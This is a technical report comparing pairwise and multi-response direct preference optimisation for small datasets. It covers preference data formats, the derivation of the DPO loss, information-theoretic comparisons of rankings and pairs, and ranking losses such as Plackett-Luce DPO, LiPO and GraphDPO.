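# Training on several responses per prompt versus two in direct preference optimisation, with small datasets in focus

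## Preference data and the DPO objective

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that gives a response a numerical quality score, and then train the language model by trial and error to write responses that score well. DPO trains the language model directly on the judgements, without a reward model or trial and error. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rates DPO slightly below reinforcement learning in final quality but recommends that most practitioners start with it, using machine-made judgements.

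Standard DPO uses two responses per prompt. Many preference datasets have four or more, and some newer methods train on all of them with a single loss. In this report, K is the number of responses per prompt used in training. Training with K = 2 is called pairwise, and training with K ≥ 3 is called multi-response. Whether a larger K helps, particularly with only a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, depends first on what the data contain.

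### How preference data are made

Someone collects prompts, one or more models write several responses to each, and a judge compares the responses. The judge can be a person, a strong language model with a marking scheme, a reward model, or a simple rule such as checking the final answer to a maths problem. Human judges are expensive, and Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Machine judges cost far less. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) puts the GPT-4o annotation for Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models, at about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or under four cents each.

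The judgements take one of four forms. The simplest is a pair, with one preferred and one dispreferred response. A pair records which response won, but not by how much. Some labelling interfaces also let annotators record the strength of their preference. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers then usually keep only which response won.

A ranked list orders K responses from best to worst. For the InstructGPT models, OpenAI's early instruction-following systems, labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that this made collecting comparisons faster. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give six and nine give 36. A ranking also has more room for errors than a pair. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally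 Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, list near-ties, inconsistent annotators and reward-model error among the causes of these errors.

Some preference data divides the responses to a prompt into a preferred group and a dispreferred group, with no ranking within either. Tasks with right and wrong answers naturally produce data in this form. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) samples several solutions to each maths problem and sorts them by whether the final answer is correct, so one problem may have six correct solutions and another only one.

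Responses with a numerical score each are the richest form of preference data, and a developer can derive the other forms from them. Sorting the responses by score gives a ranking (if there are no ties) but loses the size of the gaps. Splitting them by score gives two groups but loses the order within each group. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, split at the mean score for each prompt, while Leng and colleagues, in their experiments on general instructions, take equal numbers of responses from the top and bottom of a reward model's scores. Picking one response from each group gives a pair. None of these steps can be reversed, so the scores are worth keeping.

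### From four responses to one pair

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built UltraFeedback, the best-known example of scored data, from 63,967 prompts. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from small open models to GPT-4, and collected one response from each. GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They showed it all four responses at once because scoring standards tend to drift between separate readings.

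DPO cannot use four scored responses directly, so developers reduce them to a pair. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a seven-billion-parameter chat model on UltraFeedback, taking the response with the highest mean score as preferred and a random one of the other three as dispreferred. They decided against using the lowest-scored response because a random choice gives more variety and makes the training task harder. The resulting dataset, UltraFeedback Binarized, is still in use, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives its size as 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes nearly the same procedure, in which GPT-4o scores four responses on the same four aspects and the response with the highest mean is paired with a random lower-scoring one. Both datasets leave half of the generated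 and scored responses out of DPO training.

Gupta and colleagues describe standard practice as keeping the most preferred and the least preferred response and discarding the rest, but the losing response in UltraFeedback Binarized is chosen at random. There is no single standard, and the choice affects any comparison with multi-response training. In this report, a best-worst pair consists of the highest-scored and the lowest-scored response. A random pair consists of one response drawn at random from the preferred ones and one from the dispreferred ones, as in Leng and colleagues' ordinary DPO baseline. The Zephyr rule combines the two by pairing the highest-scored response with a random loser.

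Some preference datasets never had more than two responses per prompt. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took every preferred response from a model with 32 billion parameters and every dispreferred one from a model with 0.6 billion. They used the difference in model size, rather than a judge, to decide which response was preferred. Anyone using such data would have to generate and rank new responses before trying a larger K.

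Papers on these methods often use two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. The baseline is the older text-davinci-003 in version 1 and GPT-4-turbo in version 2. Version 2 also has a length-controlled win rate to offset the judge's bias towards long answers. In MT-Bench, a model answers questions from eight areas, each with a follow-up question, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10.

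### Three meanings of dataset size

UltraFeedback has 63,967 prompts and 255,864 responses, from which Cui and colleagues count 340,025 pairs. Any of these figures could be taken as the size of the dataset, though the largest is more than five times the smallest. Four responses per prompt make six pairs, so the full number of pairs would be about 384,000. Responses with equal scores form no pair, which probably explains the shortfall. When the dataset is cut to one pair per prompt, the number of comparisons falls to the number of prompts.

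Counting comparisons makes a preference dataset look largest, but it is the least informative measure of the dataset's size. The reward model for InstructGPT had 33,000 training prompts with four to nine responses each, which gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These were far from independent, since each of a prompt's K responses appeared in K−1 comparisons. When the InstructGPT developers shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were separate data, the reward model overfitted within a single pass.

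Counting prompts leaves out how many responses each prompt has. *Multi-Response Preference Optimization with Augmented Ranking Dataset* (Gwon, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the size 13,000 to two training runs that share the same prompts, although one uses two responses per prompt and the other uses four, so the second has twice as much text to learn from. Unless stated otherwise, "dataset size" here means N, the number of distinct prompts. N and K, the number of responses per prompt, together determine how many responses a method uses. A small dataset is therefore one with few prompts, however many responses each has.

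### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal that RLHF already had. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from which training starts. The aim is to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

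The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as $\pi$ moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards strange text for which the reward estimate is unreliable, or towards repeating a single high-scoring answer.

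This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by −β turns it, for each prompt, into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence has its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. So the best model is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response's probability scaled by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then normalised.

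As a recipe for training this is of little use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the formula also works in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stand for the probabilities that the two models give to the response $y$.

The reward of a response is now a log-probability ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

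The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests, relates the preference data to rewards. It sets the probability that response $y_1$ is preferred to response $y_2$ at $\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. A probability suits the data better than a fixed verdict because the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time.

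Only the difference in rewards matters in this model. The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, because both answer the same prompt, and so it cancels. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and call what remains the implicit reward:

$$u_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ again stand for the probabilities that the two models give to $y$.

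Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the data by maximum likelihood then means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w)-u_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the dispreferred one, and the average runs over the pairs in the dataset. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The substitution costs no generality: Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards which differ only by a term depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same best model.

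The cancellation works for any number of responses to one prompt. The appendix to the original paper gives a version of the loss for full rankings, based on the Plackett-Luce model, though Lambert notes that people use it far less than the pairwise version.

The derivation depends on the reference model, which generates the responses in the original setup. Public datasets usually contain text from other models. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses, then using it as the reference.

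### What the gradient does

The gradient shows how a single pair changes the model:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\;\sigma(u_l-u_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

with $u_w$ and $u_l$ as the implicit rewards of the preferred and the dispreferred response. The bracket gives the direction, towards the preferred response and away from the dispreferred one. The factor $\sigma(u_l-u_w)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how hard the pair pushes.

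At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the implicit rewards order a pair wrongly, with a margin of −2, its weight rises to 0.88. For a correctly ordered pair, the weight falls as the margin grows, to 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.05 at 3 and less than 0.01 at 5. A well-separated pair therefore has almost no further influence on training, although its weight never reaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version of the loss without this weight and found that it could make the model degenerate.

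### Four responses, one of them out of place

Suppose a labeller has ranked four responses to one prompt, and training is under way. The implicit rewards currently stand as follows.

| Response | Labeller's rank | Implicit reward u |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 (best) | 0.5 |
| y₂ | 2 | 0.8 |
| y₃ | 3 | −0.2 |
| y₄ | 4 (worst) | −0.6 |

With β = 0.1, the value Tunstall and colleagues used for Zephyr, an implicit reward of 0.5 means that the model gives y₁ about 148 times the probability that the reference model gives it. Responses in UltraFeedback have 305 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, and over that length a factor of 148 works out to an average increase of less than 2 per cent per token.

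The implicit rewards rank the responses in the same order as the labeller, except that y₂ is above y₁. For the best-worst pair, y₁ against y₄, the DPO margin is 0.5 − (−0.6) = 1.1. The loss is −log σ(1.1), about 0.29, and the gradient weight is σ(−1.1), about 0.25, half of what it was at the start of training. By this measure, the policy needs only a modest correction on this prompt.

The model's one ranking mistake, giving y₂ a higher implicit reward than y₁, does not affect the loss. Changing the implicit reward of y₂ from 0.8 to 8 or −8 would leave the loss at 0.29, because y₂ does not occur in it. Training on this pair may still correct the order if it happens to raise the implicit reward of y₁ above that of y₂, but the loss does not depend on their order. The Zephyr rule would include the mistake in the loss one time in three, when it picks y₂ as the dispreferred response. The margin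 is then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, with a loss of about 0.85 and a gradient weight of about 0.57. The other two possible draws leave y₂ out, and since developers usually make the draw once, before training, y₂ would then be left out of every pass over the data.

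## What a single pair leaves out

A ranking of four responses yields six comparisons, and a best-worst pair keeps only one. Training on that pair alone discards less than five sixths of the information in the ranking, because the six comparisons overlap.

### Six comparisons from one ranking

If four responses are equally good, all 24 possible rankings are equally likely. Before any comparison is known, y₁ has a probability of 1/2 of beating y₃. If y₁ beats y₂, the probability rises to 2/3, because a response that has won one comparison is more likely to be near the top. If y₂ also beats y₃, the probability rises to 1, and comparing y₁ with y₃ adds no information. Six independent comparisons could come out in 64 ways, and 40 of those contain a cycle, which no ranking can produce.

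Some of the comparisons in a ranking are independent under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. The model fills one place at a time, choosing each remaining response with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) point out in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that, under this model, comparisons with no response in common are independent and each follows the Bradley-Terry model. A ranking of four responses therefore contains at least two independent comparisons, such as y₁ against y₂ and y₃ against y₄, and is worth somewhere between two and six pairs.

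### The information in a ranking of four

Fisher information gives a more exact figure. It measures how precisely an observation determines an unknown quantity, and it adds up over independent observations, so one observation with twice the information gives as much precision as two. Here the unknown quantities are the K rewards, so the information is a matrix, and its trace (the sum of its diagonal) gives a single total.

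Wu and colleagues show that the curvature of the Plackett-Luce loss is a sum of covariances, one for each stage of the ranking. If every response has its own free reward, the trace of each covariance is easy to find. At a stage with m equally good responses left, each has a probability of 1/m of being picked. The variance of "this response was picked" is (1/m)(1 − 1/m), and the sum over all m responses is 1 − 1/m. Adding up the stages gives

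$$\operatorname{tr} I_K=\sum_{m=1}^{K}\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)=K-\Big(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K\Big).$$

The information is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for a pair and 4 − 2.08 = 1.92 for a ranking of four. If the judge names only the best of four, only the first stage counts, and the information is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

| What the judge reports | Information | Equivalent number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 0.50 | 1 |
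| The winner of four | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Two separate pairs | 1.00 | 2 |
| The best two of four, in no order | 1.36 | 2.7 |
| A full ranking of four | 1.92 | 3.8 |
| Six pairs, each judged independently | 3.00 | 6 |

A ranking of four is thus worth about 3.8 pairs, so 500 prompts with four ranked responses each carry as much information about rewards as roughly 1,900 pairs. But the ranking uses twice as many responses per prompt as a pair does. It carries only about 1.9 times as much information as two separate pairs, which also use four responses. This factor rises with K, to 2.6 for a ranking of eight against four pairs, but stays below 4 because the information in a ranking is always less than K and the information in K/2 pairs is K/4.

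Most of the information that a full ranking adds to a single pair is about the responses the pair leaves out. For the difference between the rewards of y₁ and y₄, a direct comparison has an information of 0.25 and the full ranking has 0.32, only 28 per cent more. The ranking is equally informative about each of the other five reward differences, about which the pair gives no information. This matters more if the model needs to tell a good response from a mediocre one than if it only needs to tell a good response from a bad one.

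Several assumptions lie behind these figures:

- The judge's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, and the training loss makes full use of them.
- All the rewards are equal. With rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the information in a ranking falls to 1.29, but that of a randomly chosen pair falls further, to 0.28, so the factor rises from 3.8 to about 4.6.
- Each response has its own reward. A language model computes all its implicit rewards from the same parameters, so one comparison also changes the rewards of responses it does not include.
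- Only the rewards of responses to these particular prompts count. The calculation gives no credit for a new prompt, which may teach the model something that no number of responses to an old prompt could.

The last assumption is the most serious for a small dataset. Four responses to each of 500 prompts may show clearly which answers to those prompts are good but provide little information about how to answer the prompts users will send.

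### How many comparisons a learner needs

In theorems about larger comparisons, as in the table, what matters most is how much of the ranking the judge reports. In *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, Saha and Gopalan (2018) study a learner that looks for the best of n items. In each round, it picks k items and sees a noisy judgement drawn from the Plackett-Luce model. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return an item that would beat the best one more than 1/2 − ε of the time.

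If the judgement names only the winner, the number of rounds needed is of the order

$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta,$$

whatever the value of k. Showing the judge ten items instead of two does not improve the rate. A larger set tests more items at once, but each of them is less likely to win, and the two effects cancel. The information calculation gives a similar picture, since the winner of K responses has an information of 1 − 1/K, which stays below that of two pairs however large K becomes.

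If the judge ranks the top m items, the lower bound on the number of rounds falls by a factor of m, and Saha and Gopalan give algorithms that reach it up to logarithmic factors. In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018), they also find that for the harder task of ranking all n items, winners alone do not improve the rate, but ranking the top m reduces the number of rounds by a factor of m.

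These results are measured in rounds, and a round with a larger k needs more responses. A full ranking of k items cuts the number of rounds by a factor of about k, but each round uses k items, so the total number of items shown to the judge falls by a constant factor at most. The setting also differs from DPO because the learner chooses each comparison based on earlier ones and can show the same item many times, whereas in a preference dataset the judge usually sees each response once.

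In a small robotics experiment, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared rankings with choices of a single favourite on a driving task and a lunar-landing task, with 25 queries each. Rankings led to the true reward faster, whether each query had three options or five. Rankings of three did as well as favourites out of five.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

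A developer with full rankings can fit the Plackett-Luce model to them directly or, as the InstructGPT developers did, split each ranking of K responses into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse both methods in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the judge follows the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a linear function of known, fixed features, as if only the last layer of a network were being trained. They also assume that the features and parameters are bounded.

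Both methods then converge on the true reward. With d features and n ranked prompts, the error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, measured in the directions that the data cover. The bound for the full-ranking method is larger by a factor of K², but Zhu and colleagues think this comes from a loose proof. For large n, the full-ranking method has the smaller variance.

When all responses have equal rewards and each reward is a free parameter, their variance formulas imply that splitting a ranking of four responses into pairs is about 94 per cent as efficient as fitting the ranking directly. For nine responses, the figure is about 88 per cent. A ranking of four split into six pairs therefore gives about as much information as 3.6 separate pairs, compared with 3.8 for the full ranking. Nearly all of the gain over a single pair comes from using the other two responses, and very little from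 the Plackett-Luce loss.

The loss treats the six pairs split from the ranking as independent, which implies an information of 3.0, but the ranking supplies less than two thirds of that. Any estimate that assumes the pairs are independent will therefore understate the uncertainty.

These theorems compare two ways of using the same rankings, so they do not show that a developer should prefer 500 prompts with four responses each to 1,000 prompts with two. They also do not cover training a whole language model, whose features change as it learns.

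### When the judge's errors are not independent

The Plackett-Luce model is equivalent to adding a random error to each response's true reward and sorting the responses by the total. The errors are drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The model's main weakness is therefore its assumption that the judge's errors on different responses are unrelated.

Wang and colleagues study a learner that estimates how often A beats B. It can put K/2 copies of A and K/2 copies of B into a single ranking and, under the Plackett-Luce (PL) model, extract K/2 independent comparisons. The number of queries needed then falls roughly in proportion to K, up to a limit. But they warn that the benefit "might be an artifact of the PL model", because a human judge is unlikely to rank each copy independently. Someone who prefers A to B will probably put every copy of A first, in which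 case the K/2 comparisons contain no more information than one.

Several responses sampled from one model can be nearly identical. Four answers to a maths problem may use the same method and contain the same mistake, and a judge who misses it in one answer will probably miss it in all of them. Similarly, a judge's preference for long answers affects all six comparisons. In such cases a ranking of four is worth less than 3.8 pairs, and you can't tell how much less from the ranking alone.

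*Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) extends results like Saha and Gopalan's to many other error distributions, so the gain is not specific to the Gumbel distribution. The extension still requires independent errors, so Wang and colleagues' objection applies to it too.

### The bias bound for multi-preference optimisation

Gupta and colleagues propose multi-preference optimisation (MPO), which trains on a group of preferred responses and a group of dispreferred ones. They offer a different argument for larger groups, a theorem that "alignment bias" falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, where k is the number of preferred responses per prompt. If the two groups are the same size, k is half of K, the total number of responses per prompt.

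"Bias" has a narrow meaning here. Take any measurable attribute of a response, such as its length. Each prompt has a distribution of acceptable responses, and these have some average length. The bias is the gap between the trained model's average length and the average length of acceptable responses, with both averages taken over all prompts. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[B^{(k)}\big]\le\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}},$$

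where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest standard deviation of the attribute for any prompt.

The proof uses the usual argument about sample means. If the lengths of acceptable responses have a standard deviation of 150 tokens, one random response will typically be within 150 tokens of the average, and the mean of four will typically be within 75. The proof then sets the trained model's average equal to the average of its preferred examples.

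The proof depends mostly on that last step, but does not derive it from the MPO loss. The step follows from an assumption that the model can represent the true distribution given enough data, and the proof does not use the dispreferred responses. But there is no evident reason why a contrastive loss would reproduce the average length of the preferred responses. If those are longer than the dispreferred ones, training may push the model towards answers longer than any of the preferred ones.

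The theorem also assumes that the preferred responses are independent random draws from the acceptable ones. In one of their main experiments, Gupta and colleagues generated five responses per prompt and took the two with the highest reward-model scores as preferred. Those two are not random draws, and if the reward model gives long answers higher scores, taking more of the top-scoring responses will not remove the resulting error.

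Even if all the assumptions hold, the bound is no reason to prefer more responses per prompt to more prompts. The bias is an average over prompts, and errors on different prompts partly cancel. With N independent prompts, the same argument gives $\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt{Nk}$. In the example above, 1,000 prompts with one preferred response each would typically miss the average by less than 5 tokens, and doubling N would reduce this as much as doubling k. So the theorem describes ordinary sampling error, which pairwise training can also reduce with more prompts.

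### When pairs are enough

Other pairs can supply the information that a single pair leaves out. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if the preferences in a dataset fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward that minimises the pairwise loss reproduces them exactly for every pair of responses that the data can contain. This holds given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to express the reward.

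Not every pair of responses has to be compared. If y₁ is compared with y₂ and y₂ with y₃, the two reward differences add up to the difference between y₁ and y₃. Zhu and colleagues note that, for a fixed set of responses, the rewards are determined up to a constant if the comparisons form a connected network. A single pair from four responses leaves the other two unconnected, so it cannot determine their rewards. The model has to infer those from similar responses to other prompts, which is why coverage across the whole dataset matters more than coverage within any one prompt.

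Under these conditions, pairwise training is therefore limited by a shortage of data, not by a built-in ceiling. More prompts can make up the shortage, so on this account the advantage of a larger K should shrink as N grows. Pukdee and colleagues find that how quickly the reward can be learned from pairs depends on how clear the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect the responses.

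How well the data cover the possible actions still matters. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which a learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Its expected reward stays at least 0.1 below the best possible, however many comparisons it sees, because the data contain too little information about some of the actions. A learner that marks down actions the data barely cover avoids this problem. Zhu and colleagues think the penalties that keep a model close to its starting point serve a similar purpose. DPO applies such a penalty through β.

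### When more pairs do not help

More data cannot correct a distortion caused by how the pairs were chosen. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training recovers the preferences *in the dataset*, and choosing pairs after seeing the ranking can change those preferences.

Suppose responses B, C and D are equally good, and response A beats each of them three times out of four. A judge ranks all four according to the Plackett-Luce model, and a developer keeps one pair. If that pair is A and B, the odds that A is the preferred response depend on the developer's rule for choosing the pair.

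| How the developer picks the pair | Odds of A over B | Reward gap that DPO would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses drawn before the judge ranks them | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| The top response and a random other one (the Zephyr rule) | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| One at random from the top two, one from the bottom two | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| The best-worst pair | 10 to 1 | 2.30 |

In the last row, A comes first half the time, and B then comes last a third of the time, so the probability of both is 1/6. In the reverse case, B comes first with probability 1/6, and A then finishes behind both C and D with probability 1/10, which gives 1/60. By keeping only the best and worst responses, the developer discards most of the cases in which B narrowly beats A.

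The best-worst rule keeps the responses in the same order here but more than doubles the gap between A and the rest. This has the same effect on the ideal model as cutting β by more than half, and adding prompts does not remove it. The Zephyr rule avoids this distortion, an advantage that Tunstall and colleagues did not mention. These results assume a noisy judge. If a reward model gives the same scores every time, A always wins, and no finite gap fits the data under any of the four rules.

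Pairs from two different models can change the meaning of the reward as well as its scale. Pukdee and colleagues show that if one source supplies all the preferred responses and another independently supplies all the dispreferred ones, the Bradley-Terry model fits automatically. The reward it recovers is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the two sources give to the response. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 data are of this kind. With unlimited data, training would learn how much more likely the large model is than the small one to have written a given response. That may be a good stand-in for quality, but more pairs of the same kind will not bring it any closer to a judge's opinion.

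A different permanent limit appears when the preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that human preferences can be cyclic. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce these preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then converges to the closest fit, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards are equal. If the data never compare A with C, the fit puts A well above C and predicts that A wins 84 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

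A Plackett-Luce ranking loss also has this problem, because it too gives each response a single reward, and the Bradley-Terry model is its special case for two responses. Using every response at least includes every comparison within a prompt, so the compromise no longer depends on which pair the developer kept.

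## Choosing a loss for several responses

The form of the labels narrows the choice of loss. Full rankings suit losses that use the order of the responses. Labels that mark answers as right or wrong only sort them into two groups. Scores let a developer use both the order of the responses and the size of the gaps between them.

Most of the losses are identical to DPO when K = 2. With more responses, they differ mainly in how they divide the training signal among the responses to a prompt. We can compare them by the push on each response, which is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to that response's implicit reward u. A positive push raises the implicit reward.

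In the running example, the labeller ranked four responses from y₁ (best) to y₄ (worst), and their implicit rewards are 0.5, 0.8, −0.2 and −0.6. Training on the best-worst pair gives y₁ a push of +0.25 and y₄ a push of −0.25. It gives y₂ no push, even though y₂'s implicit reward is wrongly higher than y₁'s.

### Plackett-Luce DPO, stage by stage

If y₁ is the labeller's first choice, y₂ the second and so on, the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking is

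$$P(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_K)=\prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

The last place needs no factor because only one response is left. Rafailov and colleagues then replace each reward with the implicit reward, and the β log Z(x) term cancels at every stage, as it does for a pair. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\Big(\log\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{u_j}-u_i\Big).$$

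With K = 2 there is a single stage, whose probability is σ(u₁ − u₂), and the loss is exactly the DPO loss. The running example has three stages.

| Stage | Responses left | Labeller's choice | Model's probability for it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄ | y₁ | 0.31 | 1.16 |
| 2 | y₂, y₃, y₄ | y₂ | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 3 | y₃, y₄ | y₃ | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The total is 2.15. More than half of it comes from stage 1, where the model gives y₂ a higher probability than y₁. If the implicit reward of y₂ were 8 instead of 0.8, the total would rise to 8.01, while the loss on the best-worst pair would stay at 0.29.

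The push on a response is 1 if it wins a stage and 0 if it doesn't, minus the sum of its probabilities at the stages it takes part in. For y₁ that is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. For y₂ it is 1 − 0.42 − 0.62 = −0.04, because stage 1 pushes it down about as much as stage 2 pushes it up. The pushes on y₃ and y₄ are +0.02 and −0.66. Training therefore corrects the order of y₁ and y₂ almost entirely by raising y₁.

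A related method, Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), uses the same ranking loss and, according to Gwon and colleagues, also fine-tunes the model on the top-ranked response.

### Weighting the pairs

Another way to use a full ranking is to apply the DPO loss to all six pairs and average the results. In the example, this all-pairs loss is 0.43, and a third of it comes from the one wrongly ordered pair. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) sums the pair losses instead of averaging them. The sum grows with K, so averaging makes it easier to keep the same learning rate when K changes.

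They have two objections to losses that use only the order. Three responses with scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 produce the same loss as three with scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the second ranking is close to a coin toss. Such losses also force an order on responses that are really tied. Their own loss, LiPO-λ, borrows a weight from research on search engines:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}=\sum_{i<j}\Delta_{ij}\log\big(1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}\big),\qquad \Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\Big|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\Big|.$$

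Here ψ is the judge's label on a scale from 0 to 1, and τ is the response's rank under the model's current implicit rewards. The first factor is large when the labels are far apart. For the best and worst of the three responses above, it is about 50 times larger with the widely spaced scores than with the close ones. The second factor is largest for pairs that include the model's top-ranked response.

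When only a ranking is available, Liu, Qin and colleagues set ψ to the number of responses that a response beats, divided by K. In the running example, this gives 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The pair y₂ and y₄ then has 36 per cent of the total weight because the model currently ranks y₂ first. The wrongly ordered pair, y₁ and y₂, has 15 per cent, slightly less than the 17 per cent it would have under equal weights. The pair y₃ and y₄ has only 2 per cent. On this prompt, the weights do nothing extra to correct the mistake, and their main effect is to remove almost all training on the order of the two worst responses.

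That makes sense for a search engine, whose users look mostly at the first few results, but it is less clearly right for a language model, which shows users one newly written response instead of a ranked list.

With K = 2, the two responses always hold positions 1 and 2, so the second factor is constant. LiPO-λ is then DPO with each prompt weighted by the gap between its two labels. If there are no scores, it is plain DPO multiplied by a constant.

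### Ties and responses that cannot be compared

Suppose the labeller could not separate y₁ from y₂ but ranked y₃ and y₄ below them. A developer who uses Plackett-Luce has to pick an order for y₁ and y₂, and training then drives their rewards apart for no reason. GraphDPO, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Beyond Pairs*, avoids this by comparing each response only with those that are strictly worse. If D(i) is the set of responses that response i beats, its loss is

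$$\ell_i=-u_i+\log\Big(e^{u_i}+\sum_{j\in D(i)}e^{u_j}\Big),$$

and the loss for the prompt is the average over all responses that beat at least one other. With y₁ and y₂ tied, the terms for y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 0.60, 0.48 and 0.51, for an average of 0.53. No term contains both y₁ and y₂. If there are no ties, GraphDPO is the Plackett-Luce loss divided by K − 1, and with K = 2 it is DPO.

Two responses can be incomparable without being equally good. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three programs and three tests. Program A passes tests 1 and 2, B passes only test 3, and C passes only test 1. A is better than C because it passes every test that C passes and one more. B passes a test that A and C fail but fails one that they both pass, so it has no clear order relative to either. Ranking by the number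 of tests passed, as Liu, Sun and colleagues do in their programming experiment, would also put A above B.

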